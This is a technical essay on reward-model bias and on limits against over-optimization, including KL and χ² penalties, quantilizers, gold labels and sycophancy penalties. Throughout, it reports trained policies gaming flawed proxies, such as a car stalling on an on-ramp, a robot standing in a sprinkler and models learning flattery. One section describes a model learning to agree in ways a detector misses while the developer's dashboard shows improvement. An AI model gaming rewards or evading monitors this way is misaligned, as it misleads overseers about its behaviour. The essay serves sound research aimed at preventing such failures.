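Disagreement among reward models is more informative when their biases differ. Some of the models that Fein and colleagues tested favored longer answers and others favored shorter ones, so a panel that mixed them would disagree about length and partly cancel the bias. But all five gave extra credit to confident wording, and mixing them would not expose that. A developer who wants a varied panel needs to know which biases each model has, and the fact that models come from different companies is weak evidence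 that their biases differ.

In Kohli's main data set, all nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 of the 1,000 items. These unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time and wrong on 29 items. If the judges' errors had been independent, a unanimous verdict would almost never have been wrong. A penalty on disagreement would have been zero on all 29 of those items.

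## When does a budget still limit the damage?

Averaging more judges cannot remove a bias they share, but a budget can limit the damage if the reference policy rarely writes the answers that judges overrate and the budget limits how much likelier each individual answer can become. A budget helps little if overrated answers are already common.

A budget limits the damage from noise that is independent of quality. Russo and Zou's bound tightens as the developer cuts the budget, and if the noise is also light-tailed, selecting on the score still improves the answers, though by less than the score rises. If true value and noise each have a standard deviation of one point, the top-scoring of sixteen drafts is 2.50 points above the average score, and half of that gain is true value.

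### Rare and common outputs

Suppose the reference policy uses a certain phrase in one answer in a million, and the reward model badly overrates it. An average KL budget of 2 nats lets a new policy use the phrase in about 18% of its answers. With q = 0.179 and p = 10⁻⁶, the KL formula for a yes-or-no feature gives

$$0.179\log\frac{0.179}{10^{-6}}+0.821\log\frac{0.821}{1-10^{-6}}\approx 2.165-0.162=2.00 .$$

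A *probability-ratio cap* limits how much more likely each individual answer can become. If the phrase originally appears in one answer in a million and the cap is e² ≈ 7.39, the phrase can appear in at most 7.4 answers in a million afterward. Best-of-16 can return the phrase only if at least one of the sixteen drafts contains it, which has probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁶, or about 16 in a million.

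These budgets are about the same size in KL. A policy within the e² cap is at most 2 nats from the reference policy, and best-of-16 is at most 1.84 nats away. But KL is an average over answers, so under a KL budget the phrase can become 179,000 times as likely, a log ratio of 12.1, as long as only 18% of the answers contain it.

| Share of reference answers with the feature | Most that 2 nats of KL allow | Most that a ratio cap of e² allows | Most that best-of-16 allows |
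|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 18% | 7.4 in a million | 16 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 28% | 0.07% | 0.16% |
| 1% | 58% | 7.4% | 15% |
| 10% | 95% | 74% | 81% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |

None of the three limits protects against a feature found in 30% of answers. Making the feature appear in every answer takes 1.2 nats, which is within the KL budget. The ratio cap allows the feature's frequency to rise to 7.39 × 30%, which is more than 100%, so the cap doesn't limit it at all. The probability that all sixteen drafts lack the feature is 0.7¹⁶, or 0.3%, so best-of-16 can select an answer with the feature 99.7% of the time.

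### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a selection rule, the *quantilizer*, that stays within a ratio cap. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as ranking the reference policy's possible actions by score and picking one at random from the top fraction q. Its expected harm is at most 10 times the reference policy's if it uses the top 10%, and at most 100 times if it uses the top 1%.

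The proof is one line. The quantilizer makes each answer a at most 1/q times as likely as the reference policy does, so for any cost that is never negative,

$$\sum_a P_{\text{new}}(a)\,\text{cost}(a)\;\le\;\sum_a\frac{P_{\text{ref}}(a)}{q}\,\text{cost}(a)=\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\text{cost}] .$$

The developer does not have to know which answers are damaging, and the damage may have heavy tails. Protection of this kind also requires a ratio cap, which stops a policy from making any answer more than 1/q times as likely as the reference policy does. If a policy exceeded the cap on some answer, and all the damage came from that answer, its expected damage would be more than 1/q times the reference policy's. A quantilizer gets the highest average score within the cap by giving the best-scoring answers as much extra probability as the cap allows.

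Best-of-16 and a quantilizer with q = 1/16 both make any answer at most 16 times as likely as it was before selection. If scores are normally distributed, the quantilizer raises the average score by 1.97 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 for best-of-16. A developer can approximate the quantilizer by drawing 160 answers and picking one at random from the best ten.

Choosing at random also helps when only some of the high scores are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies an agent that cannot tell which situations report a false reward. If the agent picks at random among situations whose reported reward is at least δ, and 5% of those are false, its average true reward is at least 0.95δ. An agent that always takes the highest reported reward might pick a false one every time. Random choice helps little with a proxy that favors long answers, because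 most of the top-scoring answers are then long.

### The reference policy's own cost

A quantilizer's expected damage is at most 1/q times the reference policy's, so this guarantee is useful only when the reference policy's expected damage is small. Suppose the damage is the number of points by which labelers overrate an answer. If they overrate the rare phrase by 50 points, and the reference policy uses it in one answer in a million, the reference policy's expected damage is 0.00005 points. A quantilizer with q = 1/16 then has an expected damage of at most 0.0008 points, while a policy with 2 nats of KL from the reference policy could reach 8.9 points. But if labelers give one undeserved point for agreement, and 30% of the reference policy's answers agree, the quantilizer's cap is 16 × 0.3 = 4.8 points. Agreement can add at most one undeserved point per answer, so this cap rules out nothing.

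*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) uses the cost bound to derive a lower bound on true value. If the reference policy's average hidden cost is k, the quantilizer's average true value is at least its average score minus k/q.

The guarantee can be weak, as the three lentil answers show. Their length credits are 1, 1.5 and 4. All three share one point of credit, which does no harm, so the excess credits are 0, 0.5 and 3, and k is 1.17 if the answers are equally likely. With q = 1/3, the quantilizer always returns C, and the guarantee is 8 − 3.5 = 4.5, while C's true value is 5. Without any selection, the guarantee is 7.17 − 1.17 = 6, so sampling directly from the reference policy gives the best guarantee.

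The guarantee is weaker if labelers can also underrate answers. Measured from their average, the same three length credits are −1.17, −0.67 and +1.83. Their mean is zero, so k/q would be zero, yet always returning C still loses value. Carey's theorem therefore subtracts an extra term that depends on how far labelers can underrate an answer. If there is no limit on underrating or overrating, the guarantee holds only for imitating the reference policy, not for any quantilizer.

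*When to use quantilization* explains why k might be small. People who write down a goal may forget to mention some failures, but they are unlikely to leave out mistakes they often make. This argument is plausible for human demonstrators, but much less so for a language model that already flatters its users, like those Cheng and colleagues tested.

A smaller q raises the score but also raises the possible hidden loss, so there is a best q for each k. The table shows the best q for normally distributed scores, with k measured in standard deviations of the score.

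| Reference policy's average hidden cost, k | Best fraction to keep, q | Selection (bits) | Guaranteed gain in true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.6% | 5.3 | 1.95 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 41% | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.3 | 0.10 |

A budget protects best against bias when the reference policy's hidden cost is small compared with the spread of the scores. A developer can then select fairly hard and still be certain of an improvement. Using the table requires an estimate of k, which cannot be obtained from the scores.

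### Experiments with quantilizers

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games with flawed scores. One score rewarded a car for being far to the right instead of for reaching the finish line, and another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. The third was a pinball score that players could inflate by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey ranked recorded human games by the flawed score and trained models to imitate only the top-scoring fraction, which ranged from half to 1%.

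The quantilizers did better than agents trained directly on the flawed score in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only for the hopping robot, when the model imitated the top 1%, and did somewhat worse in the other two games. The theory predicted the opposite, because only pinball meets the conditions for a guarantee. Carey notes that the models only approximated the quantilizer because they learned from samples. The top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games.

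### Five environments where a penalty helped

Laidlaw and colleagues ran a larger test, with penalties on divergence instead of quantilizers. In every environment, the proxy correlated with true reward under a sensible base policy, which served as the reference policy, and training on the proxy alone led to an exploit:

- In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. The trained car stopped on the on-ramp for good, so the cars behind it never slowed the highway down.
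- In a pandemic simulator, the proxy left out the political cost of some restrictions.
- In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, the proxy put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- In RLHF, the proxy was a reward model based on a language model with 70 million parameters, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters stood in for true reward. Hard optimization eventually produces nonsensical text.
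- In a small grid world, a robot that waters tomatoes could stand in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes looked watered.

The table shows the median true reward from five training runs at the best penalty strength, and higher is better. "Actions" penalizes differences between the policy's choices and the base policy's, while "situations" penalizes differences in the whole distribution of situations and actions that the policy reaches. The two penalties are the same in RLHF.

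| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, situations | χ², situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same | same |
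| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Training always ended far below the base policy without a penalty and above it with a penalty on situations. In the traffic and glucose tasks, the χ² penalty on situations achieved about 85% of the improvement that Laidlaw and colleagues got by training on the true reward.

The penalties worked because the exploits were rare under the base policy. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, and the sprinkler is at the end of a narrow hallway. Laidlaw and colleagues give a similar explanation for the advantage of χ², which penalizes making a rare answer common far more than KL does. A policy that respects the e² cap has a χ² of at most 6.4. A χ² budget of 6.4 would allow the one-in-a-million phrase in 0.25% of answers, compared with 18% for 2 nats of KL. It would still allow a feature that starts in 30% of answers to appear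 in all of them, which requires a χ² of only 2.3.

In RLHF, policies trained with the χ² penalty beat the base policy at five penalty strengths spanning a factor of 100. Policies trained with the KL penalty did so at two neighbouring strengths, and one of the five KL runs at the best strength still exploited the proxy reward. GPT-4o mini preferred that run's answers to the base policy's only 12% of the time.

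A penalty that is a few times too weak can fail completely. In traffic, a χ² penalty on situations gave a median reward of −1.15 thousand at a strength of 0.00004. At half that strength, the median was similar but results varied enormously between runs, and at a quarter of it, the median fell to −54 thousand. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best strength by looking at the true reward, which a developer with only a proxy cannot do.

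The gain in RLHF was also small, with the same GPT-4o mini comparison favouring the χ²-penalised model over the base policy 52.8% of the time. Because the gold standard was synthetic, the experiment could not detect a bias that both reward models shared. The results show that a penalty prevents nonsense, which the base policy seldom writes, but they do not test whether it limits a bias toward something the base policy writes often.

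### Small changes that add up

The penalty on actions did not improve on the base policy in the glucose simulator. The exploiting policy gave only slightly less insulin at each step, which was also common under the base policy. Over time, however, this took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range, which rarely happened under the base policy.

Conversations with a chatbot can work the same way. Suppose the reference policy agrees with a mistaken user in 30% of its replies, independently each time. About six conversations in a million will then contain ten agreements in a row. If the developer uses best-of-16 on every reply and always picks an agreeing reply when there is one, this happens in 97% of conversations. If the developer instead draws sixteen whole conversations and keeps one, the rate is at most 94 in a million. Choosing ten replies one by one raises the ratio cap for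 the whole conversation from 16 to 16¹⁰, so a budget per reply does little to prevent a harm that builds up over a conversation. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

### When is a cap on harm good enough?

Even when a budget lets a bias through, it limits how much, and for rare harms this limit is easy to use. Suppose the reference policy gives dangerous storage advice in one answer in a million, and the developer can accept one in 10,000. The developer can then allow a ratio cap of 100, or 6.6 bits, so best-of-100 is acceptable. A budget on average KL would have to be 0.00036 nats to give the same assurance, and that can raise a normally distributed quality by at most 0.03 standard deviations. If the reference policy already gives dangerous advice in one answer in a thousand, that is ten times the acceptable rate before any selection, which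 a budget cannot fix.

When the biased feature is common, a budget tight enough to keep the bias small also keeps the improvement small. If agreement starts at 30%, keeping it from rising above 35% requires a KL budget of 0.006 nats. Selection within that budget can raise the average of a normally distributed quality by at most 0.11 standard deviations.

A looser budget lets the bias have more effect, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the bias does. In the earlier example, labelers give one point for agreement, and the rest of the score is normal with a standard deviation of one point. Suppose the rest is all true value, and each agreeing answer harms the user by H points. The table shows the change in average true value after ideal training with a KL penalty.

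| Total selection (bits) | Share of agreeing answers | Change if H = 2 | Change if H = 5 | Change if H = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 41% | +0.27 | −0.07 | −1.8 |
| 0.90 | 54% | +0.52 | −0.19 | −3.8 |
| 3.5 | 76% | +1.1 | −0.30 | −7.2 |
| 13.0 | 96% | +2.7 | +0.70 | −9.2 |

If the harm from agreement is 2 points, every budget helps, and the largest helps most. If it is 20 points, every budget lowers quality, and the smallest lowers it least. At 5 points, the three smaller budgets lower quality and the largest raises it, because agreement can't rise above 100% while the rest of the score keeps improving. That last gain is optimistic, since real quality would not keep improving in a straight line for 13 bits. A moderate budget is not the best choice in any of the three columns, so a developer should either select hard or not select at all. Choosing between them requires knowing H.

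## What information corrects a bias?

A developer who knows how much harm an agreeing answer does can decide whether to select hard or not at all. The developer can't learn this from the ratings, because the same scores are compatible with any ranking of the answers. The information has to come from outside the proxy, such as from gold labels, edited answers, a written standard of good behaviour, or independent reference scores. Each of these sources depends on an assumption that can't be checked using the ratings.

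### Gold labels on reference answers

Suppose a developer suspects that labelers overrate length. She draws n answers from the reference policy, gets a proxy score and a gold label for each on the same scale, and subtracts one from the other. The slope of the difference against length estimates the bias, in points per standard deviation of length. If the differences scatter around the line with standard deviation s, the standard error of the slope is about s/√n. A test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a bias of β when β is 2.8 standard errors, so she needs

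$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,s^2}{\beta^2}.$$

If a yes-or-no feature appears in a share p of the answers, its variance is p(1−p) instead of 1, so n grows by a factor of 1/(p(1−p)). The table uses s² = 2, on the assumption that the rating and the gold label each have one point of noise.

| Size of the bias (points) | Gold labels, for length | Gold labels, feature in 30% of answers | Gold labels, feature in 1% of answers |
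|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 75 | 1,590 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 300 | 6,340 |
| 0.2 | 390 | 1,870 | 39,600 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 7,480 | 159,000 |

The biases that take the most labels to detect often add the least error. Best-of-16 can raise length by at most 1.77 standard deviations, so a bias of 0.1 adds at most 0.18 points of error. A bias of 0.5 can add up to 0.89 points, and 63 gold labels are probably enough to detect it. Labeling them takes about ten hours if an expert needs ten minutes per answer.

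The formula assumes that the gold labels don't share the bias. If the labelers overrate length by 0.5 points and the experts overrate it by 0.4, the slope will be 0.1 and the developer will conclude that she has little to correct.

Reusing gold labels is a smaller problem, and an information budget does control it. Suppose she tries eight corrections and keeps the one that does best on the same 400 gold labels. If single measurements have a spread of 2 points, each average over the 400 labels has a spread of 0.1. By Russo and Zou's theorem, choosing among the eight then overstates the result by at most 0.2 points.

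### Gold labels on selected answers

Gold-labelling only reference answers can miss the errors that selection will exploit. The overrated phrase that appears in one reference answer in a million would almost certainly be absent from a sample of 10,000. Once training has put the phrase into 10% of answers, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of 50 gold-labelled answers from the new policy will contain it. Afrin and Shihab argue more generally that a judge's accuracy on a fixed benchmark cannot replace testing it on answers from a policy optimised against it.

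The developer can also check for bias without guessing which feature is responsible, by comparing the average gold label of the selected answers with that of unselected drafts. In the length example with c = 1.5 and one labeler, best-of-16 lowers true value by 0.51 points. Detecting this drop takes about 255 gold labels on each side if the labels have one point of noise, because true value varies a lot between answers. Testing directly for length bias would take fewer than ten, but the developer would have to think of length first.

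She still needs the reference answers to tell whether the winners are better or worse than what she started with. Selection can also remove the contrast she needs to estimate the slope. If 99.7% of the winners agree with the user, she would need about 21,000 gold labels to detect a half-point bias toward agreement from the winners alone. The winners also need new ratings, because they won partly through luck in their original ones.

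### Matched edits

Having people compare two versions of an answer that differ in one feature is cheap. For four of their five features, Bharadwaj and colleagues paid raters one dollar per judgement, or about 300 dollars for the 100 pairs that test each of these features. With 100 pairs, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a preference only if the split is about 64 to 36 or wider.

They also used edits to retrain their reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a feature such as padding or jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer. This gave the retraining data extra examples in which the worse answer had the feature. Nobody has to judge the new pairs, as long as adding the feature doesn't make the losing answer the better one.

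After retraining, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of the edited pairs, down from 39.4%. Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. For length, it fell by only 3.4 points on 100 pairs. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user.

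Those two increases show how the method fails. The reward models had not been overrating either feature compared with people, but retraining made them favor both less, because pairs in which the feature always loses can only lower a model's preference for it. A developer with the 300 dollars of human labels would have known to leave these features alone. Retraining hardly changed the models' scores on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The experiment did not use the corrected scores to select answers or train a model, so it does not show whether the answers would change.

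### The smallest penalty on agreement

A developer can also leave the reward model as it is and subtract points for the unwanted feature. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement with a false belief more common. As before, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of $e^{\text{score}/\lambda}$ among agreeing answers and corrections, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. Subtracting a points from every agreeing answer divides m₁ by $e^{a/\lambda}$. The odds stay where they were if

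$$a=\lambda\log\frac{m_1}{m_0},$$

and if m₁ is already no larger than m₀, no penalty is needed. They prove that among all policies that agree no more often than the reference policy, the one trained with this penalty is the closest in KL divergence to the policy that training would otherwise have produced.

If labelers add one point for agreement and the scores are otherwise alike, the formula gives a penalty of a = 1 for every λ. The penalty changes with λ in the earlier case, where one agreeing answer in ten is charming enough to outscore every correction. At λ = 2, m₁ is 1.35 and m₀ is 1.65, so the penalty is zero. At λ = 0.5, m₁ is 41.2 and m₀ is 7.4, so the penalty is 0.5 × log 5.58 = 0.86 points. A developer who set the penalty during mild training (λ = 2) and kept it when training harder (λ = 0.5) would have no protection.

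The penalty controls how often the model agrees but not how it agrees. At λ = 0.5, it brings the share of agreeing answers down from 85% to its original 50%, but 98% of those answers are now charming, up from 10%. It also leaves the reference policy's own habit in place.

Computing a separate penalty for each prompt takes too much computation at scale, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with a false belief. This penalty keeps only average agreement steady, so agreement can rise on some prompts if it falls on others. They prove these results but do not test them. They say a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman showed that subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduces sycophancy under best-of-n.

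### When selection exploits the detector

The penalty requires detecting both when a response agrees with the user and when the user is wrong, since agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model as judge, a small trained classifier, or a probe that reads the model's internal activity. Each of these is itself a proxy, and they warn that any of them will be noisy and that optimizing against it risks exploiting its systematic errors.

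Suppose 30% of the reference policy's answers agree with a mistaken user. Labelers add one point for agreement, and the developer subtracts one point whenever a detector flags an answer as agreeing. The detector flags nine in ten agreeing answers and never flags a correction. The agreeing answers it misses, 3% of the total, endorse the mistake softly, for example by planning meals around three-week-old lentils without comment.

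| λ | Agreement without a penalty | Agreement with the penalty | Agreement that the detector reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 33% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 41% | 23% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 73% | 10% |

With weak training, the penalty removes most of the problem. With strong training, the model learns to agree in the way the detector misses, so real agreement rises to 73% while the developer's dashboard shows it falling from 27% to 10%. Gold labels on the trained model's answers would expose this, provided the labelers don't rely on the same detector.

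### Length corrections

Length needs no detector, because a computer can count words exactly, but it is hard to know how many points to subtract. The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount per token. ODIN, an earlier method, splits the reward model's output into a part for length and a part for quality and uses only the second. Zhao and colleagues instead train a small network to predict an answer's score from its length alone. They then retrain the reward model on the human labels with a penalty for any correlation between its scores and those predictions, alternating between the two models every eight steps. The correction can therefore follow a curve, such as the levelling-off they found after 100 tokens.

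The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's, after the standard correction for GPT-4's own taste for length.

| Reward model | Best-of-8, Qwen2.5-7B | Best-of-8, Gemma2-9B | After training, Qwen2.5-7B | After training, Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.3% | 62.9% | 58.6% | 57.4% |
| Fixed penalty per token | 69.2% | 62.7% | 57.7% | 57.8% |
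| ODIN | 71.4% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 58.0% |
| Fitted curve | 72.6% | 66.7% | 62.2% | 59.5% |

The fixed penalty made almost no difference, and the fitted curve did best in all four columns. With the fitted curve, the trained models' answers were also about 30% shorter than with the ordinary reward model.

All of these methods try to make the score unrelated to length, which is right only if readers don't value length. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often want more detail and sometimes ask for it. Suppose an extra standard deviation of length is worth half a point to readers, but labelers give it a whole point. With 100 labelers per draft, best-of-16 selection on the biased score raises true value by 1.87 points. Removing half of the credit for length increases that gain to 1.97 points, but removing all of it reduces the gain to 1.76. We would need gold labels or matched edits to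 determine how much credit to remove.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply the same idea to any feature the developer can name. They group answers by the feature and, while training the reward model, penalise differences between the groups' score distributions. They tested this by planting a bias in the training data. In 80% of the training pairs the preferred answer opened with the words "Yes, you are right", and in the rest the rejected one did. After reinforcement learning on an ordinary reward model, there were 92.7% of test prompts for which all 50 sampled answers used the phrase. The penalty cut this to 62.6%, and to 19.8% when they applied it separately within the preferred and the rejected answers.

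The separate version probably did better because the phrase was more common in preferred answers, so a score that ranked answers well had to be correlated with the phrase overall. The users in this test had suggested the correct answer, so the test measured a verbal habit and provides little evidence about endorsing mistakes. It also counted only one fixed phrase, so it would have missed flattery in other words.

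Removing a shortcut can also reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues planted links between a topic, such as comedy, and positive film reviews, then had the model classify reviews as positive or negative. The separate penalty weakened the link most but lowered accuracy from about 74% to about 59%. The overall penalty left more of the link in place and raised accuracy to 88%. On restaurant reviews, both versions improved accuracy greatly. The better version depends on the data, and a developer needs correct labels to identify it.

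### Rubrics with visible weights

An ordinary reward model returns a single number, so it is hard to see whether flattery raised the score. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, build the score as a weighted sum of separately graded behaviours. They had a language model turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 rubric items, and used the 89 that varied in their experiments or that they wanted to adjust. Three open models then graded candidate answers on each item and ranked the same answers by how well they followed the constitution. A regression found the weights that best reproduced the rankings.

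The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma 3 12B, although models should not be sycophantic under the constitution. It was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. The outside information is the constitution, which the developer can use to determine what sign the weight should have.

Grading sycophancy from one answer is unreliable because the praise may be deserved. The grader therefore asks the model the same question without the user's opinion and checks whether the model's judgement changes. This is a matched edit of the prompt instead of the answer.

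To measure the effect, Gaebler and colleagues asked trained models to rate a text on a five-point scale after the user had said they liked or disliked it. A larger penalty on the sycophancy item substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings in all three models. The gap also narrowed for written arguments, though the models had trained only on poems and mathematical solutions. Gaebler and colleagues attribute the remaining gap partly to grading errors, since training with even a heavy penalty favours a sycophantic answer that the grader has marked as independent. Averaging several gradings would reduce errors that vary between gradings, but not errors that the grader makes every time.

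A rubric can also keep out a bias that nobody has named. Gaebler and colleagues flipped some preference labels toward gender stereotypes in job recommendations. Ordinary reward models learned the stereotype and passed it on, but the rubric score changed little. Its item on discrimination records whether a person's gender changes the recommendation but not which gender benefits, so no weight on that item could reward the stereotype. Other items could still carry it if they correlated with stereotyped answers.

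The method needs a lot of grading, about 2.35 million item grades for Gemma alone. It also assumes that the rubric covers what matters, because training can exploit any behaviour the rubric leaves out. The evidence comes from fairly weak selection. For sycophancy, the score was used to pick among five prepared answers to each prompt, which is at most 2.3 bits of selection, and the model was then trained on the chosen answers. Gaebler and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning on the same score would learn to exploit it.

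### Two independent anchors

Noise in a single gold source looks like a bias that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab remove it with two gold sources, which they call *anchors*.

Take two answers to the same prompt. Subtract the first anchor's score from the panel's score for each answer, and call the difference between the two results Δ₁. Do the same with the second anchor to get Δ₂. Comparing two answers to one prompt removes the constant offset. If the anchors' errors are unrelated to each other and to the panel's, then

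$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_1\Delta_2]=\text{variance of the panel's error within a prompt}.$$

Each Δ contains the panel's error and one anchor's noise. Multiplying the two Δs gives the panel's error squared, plus products involving anchor noise that average to zero. In Afrin and Shihab's simulation, the true variance was 0.625, and the two-anchor estimate came within 0.002 of it at every noise level. By their formula, the estimate from a single anchor with a noise variance of 1 would have been 1.625.

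The result estimates how much the panel's error varies between answers, which the bounds on selection require. It does not identify the feature responsible or provide a correction.

Anchors that share a bias distort the estimate. In the length example with c = 0.5, the panel overrates each standard deviation of length by 1.5 points, so its error variance is 2.25. The estimate of that variance drops to 1 if both anchors overrate length by half a point, and to zero if they overrate it by 1.5 points, which makes the panel look perfect. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work differently from each other, such as an exact answer checker and a separate reward model.

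They also prove a guarantee for finite samples, which adds a safety margin to the estimated variance. On grade-school maths problems with 80 pairs of answers, the margin was about 0.61 and the typical estimate 0.017, so the guarantee was no tighter than the limits of the scale. They calculate that a useful margin would take about 100,000 pairs. One anchor in this test was the answer key, which has no noise and so makes the second anchor unnecessary. For real tasks where both anchors are noisy, only a theorem and a simulation support the method so far.

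### After the first correction

Except for the comparison of winners with unselected drafts and the two-anchor estimate, these methods start from a suspected feature or a list of behaviours. Removing one bias also gives the others more influence over the choice. Suppose a score is the sum of four independent parts, each with a standard deviation of one point: the labelers' preference for length, their preference for formatting, the rest of the answer's quality, and noise. Best-of-16 raises each part by 0.88 points on average. After a perfect correction for length, it raises quality and formatting by 1.02 points each. The developer gets more quality, but also 15% more of a formatting bias that she may not have noticed.

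Experiments so far have found only mild side effects of this kind. When Gaebler and colleagues raised the reward for helpfulness, some models also gave more liberal answers to political questions. General knowledge and instruction following stayed broadly stable, although some trained models scored below their starting point. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained against several biases at once and reduced the biases toward length, jargon and vagueness. These tests covered only features the researchers had already listed, so they would not detect a shift toward anything else.

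A developer who has corrected for length should therefore select again with the new score and collect gold labels on the new winners. The developer can reuse the labels on the unselected drafts, since the reference policy has not changed, but the labels on the old winners are for answers that the corrected score may no longer choose.
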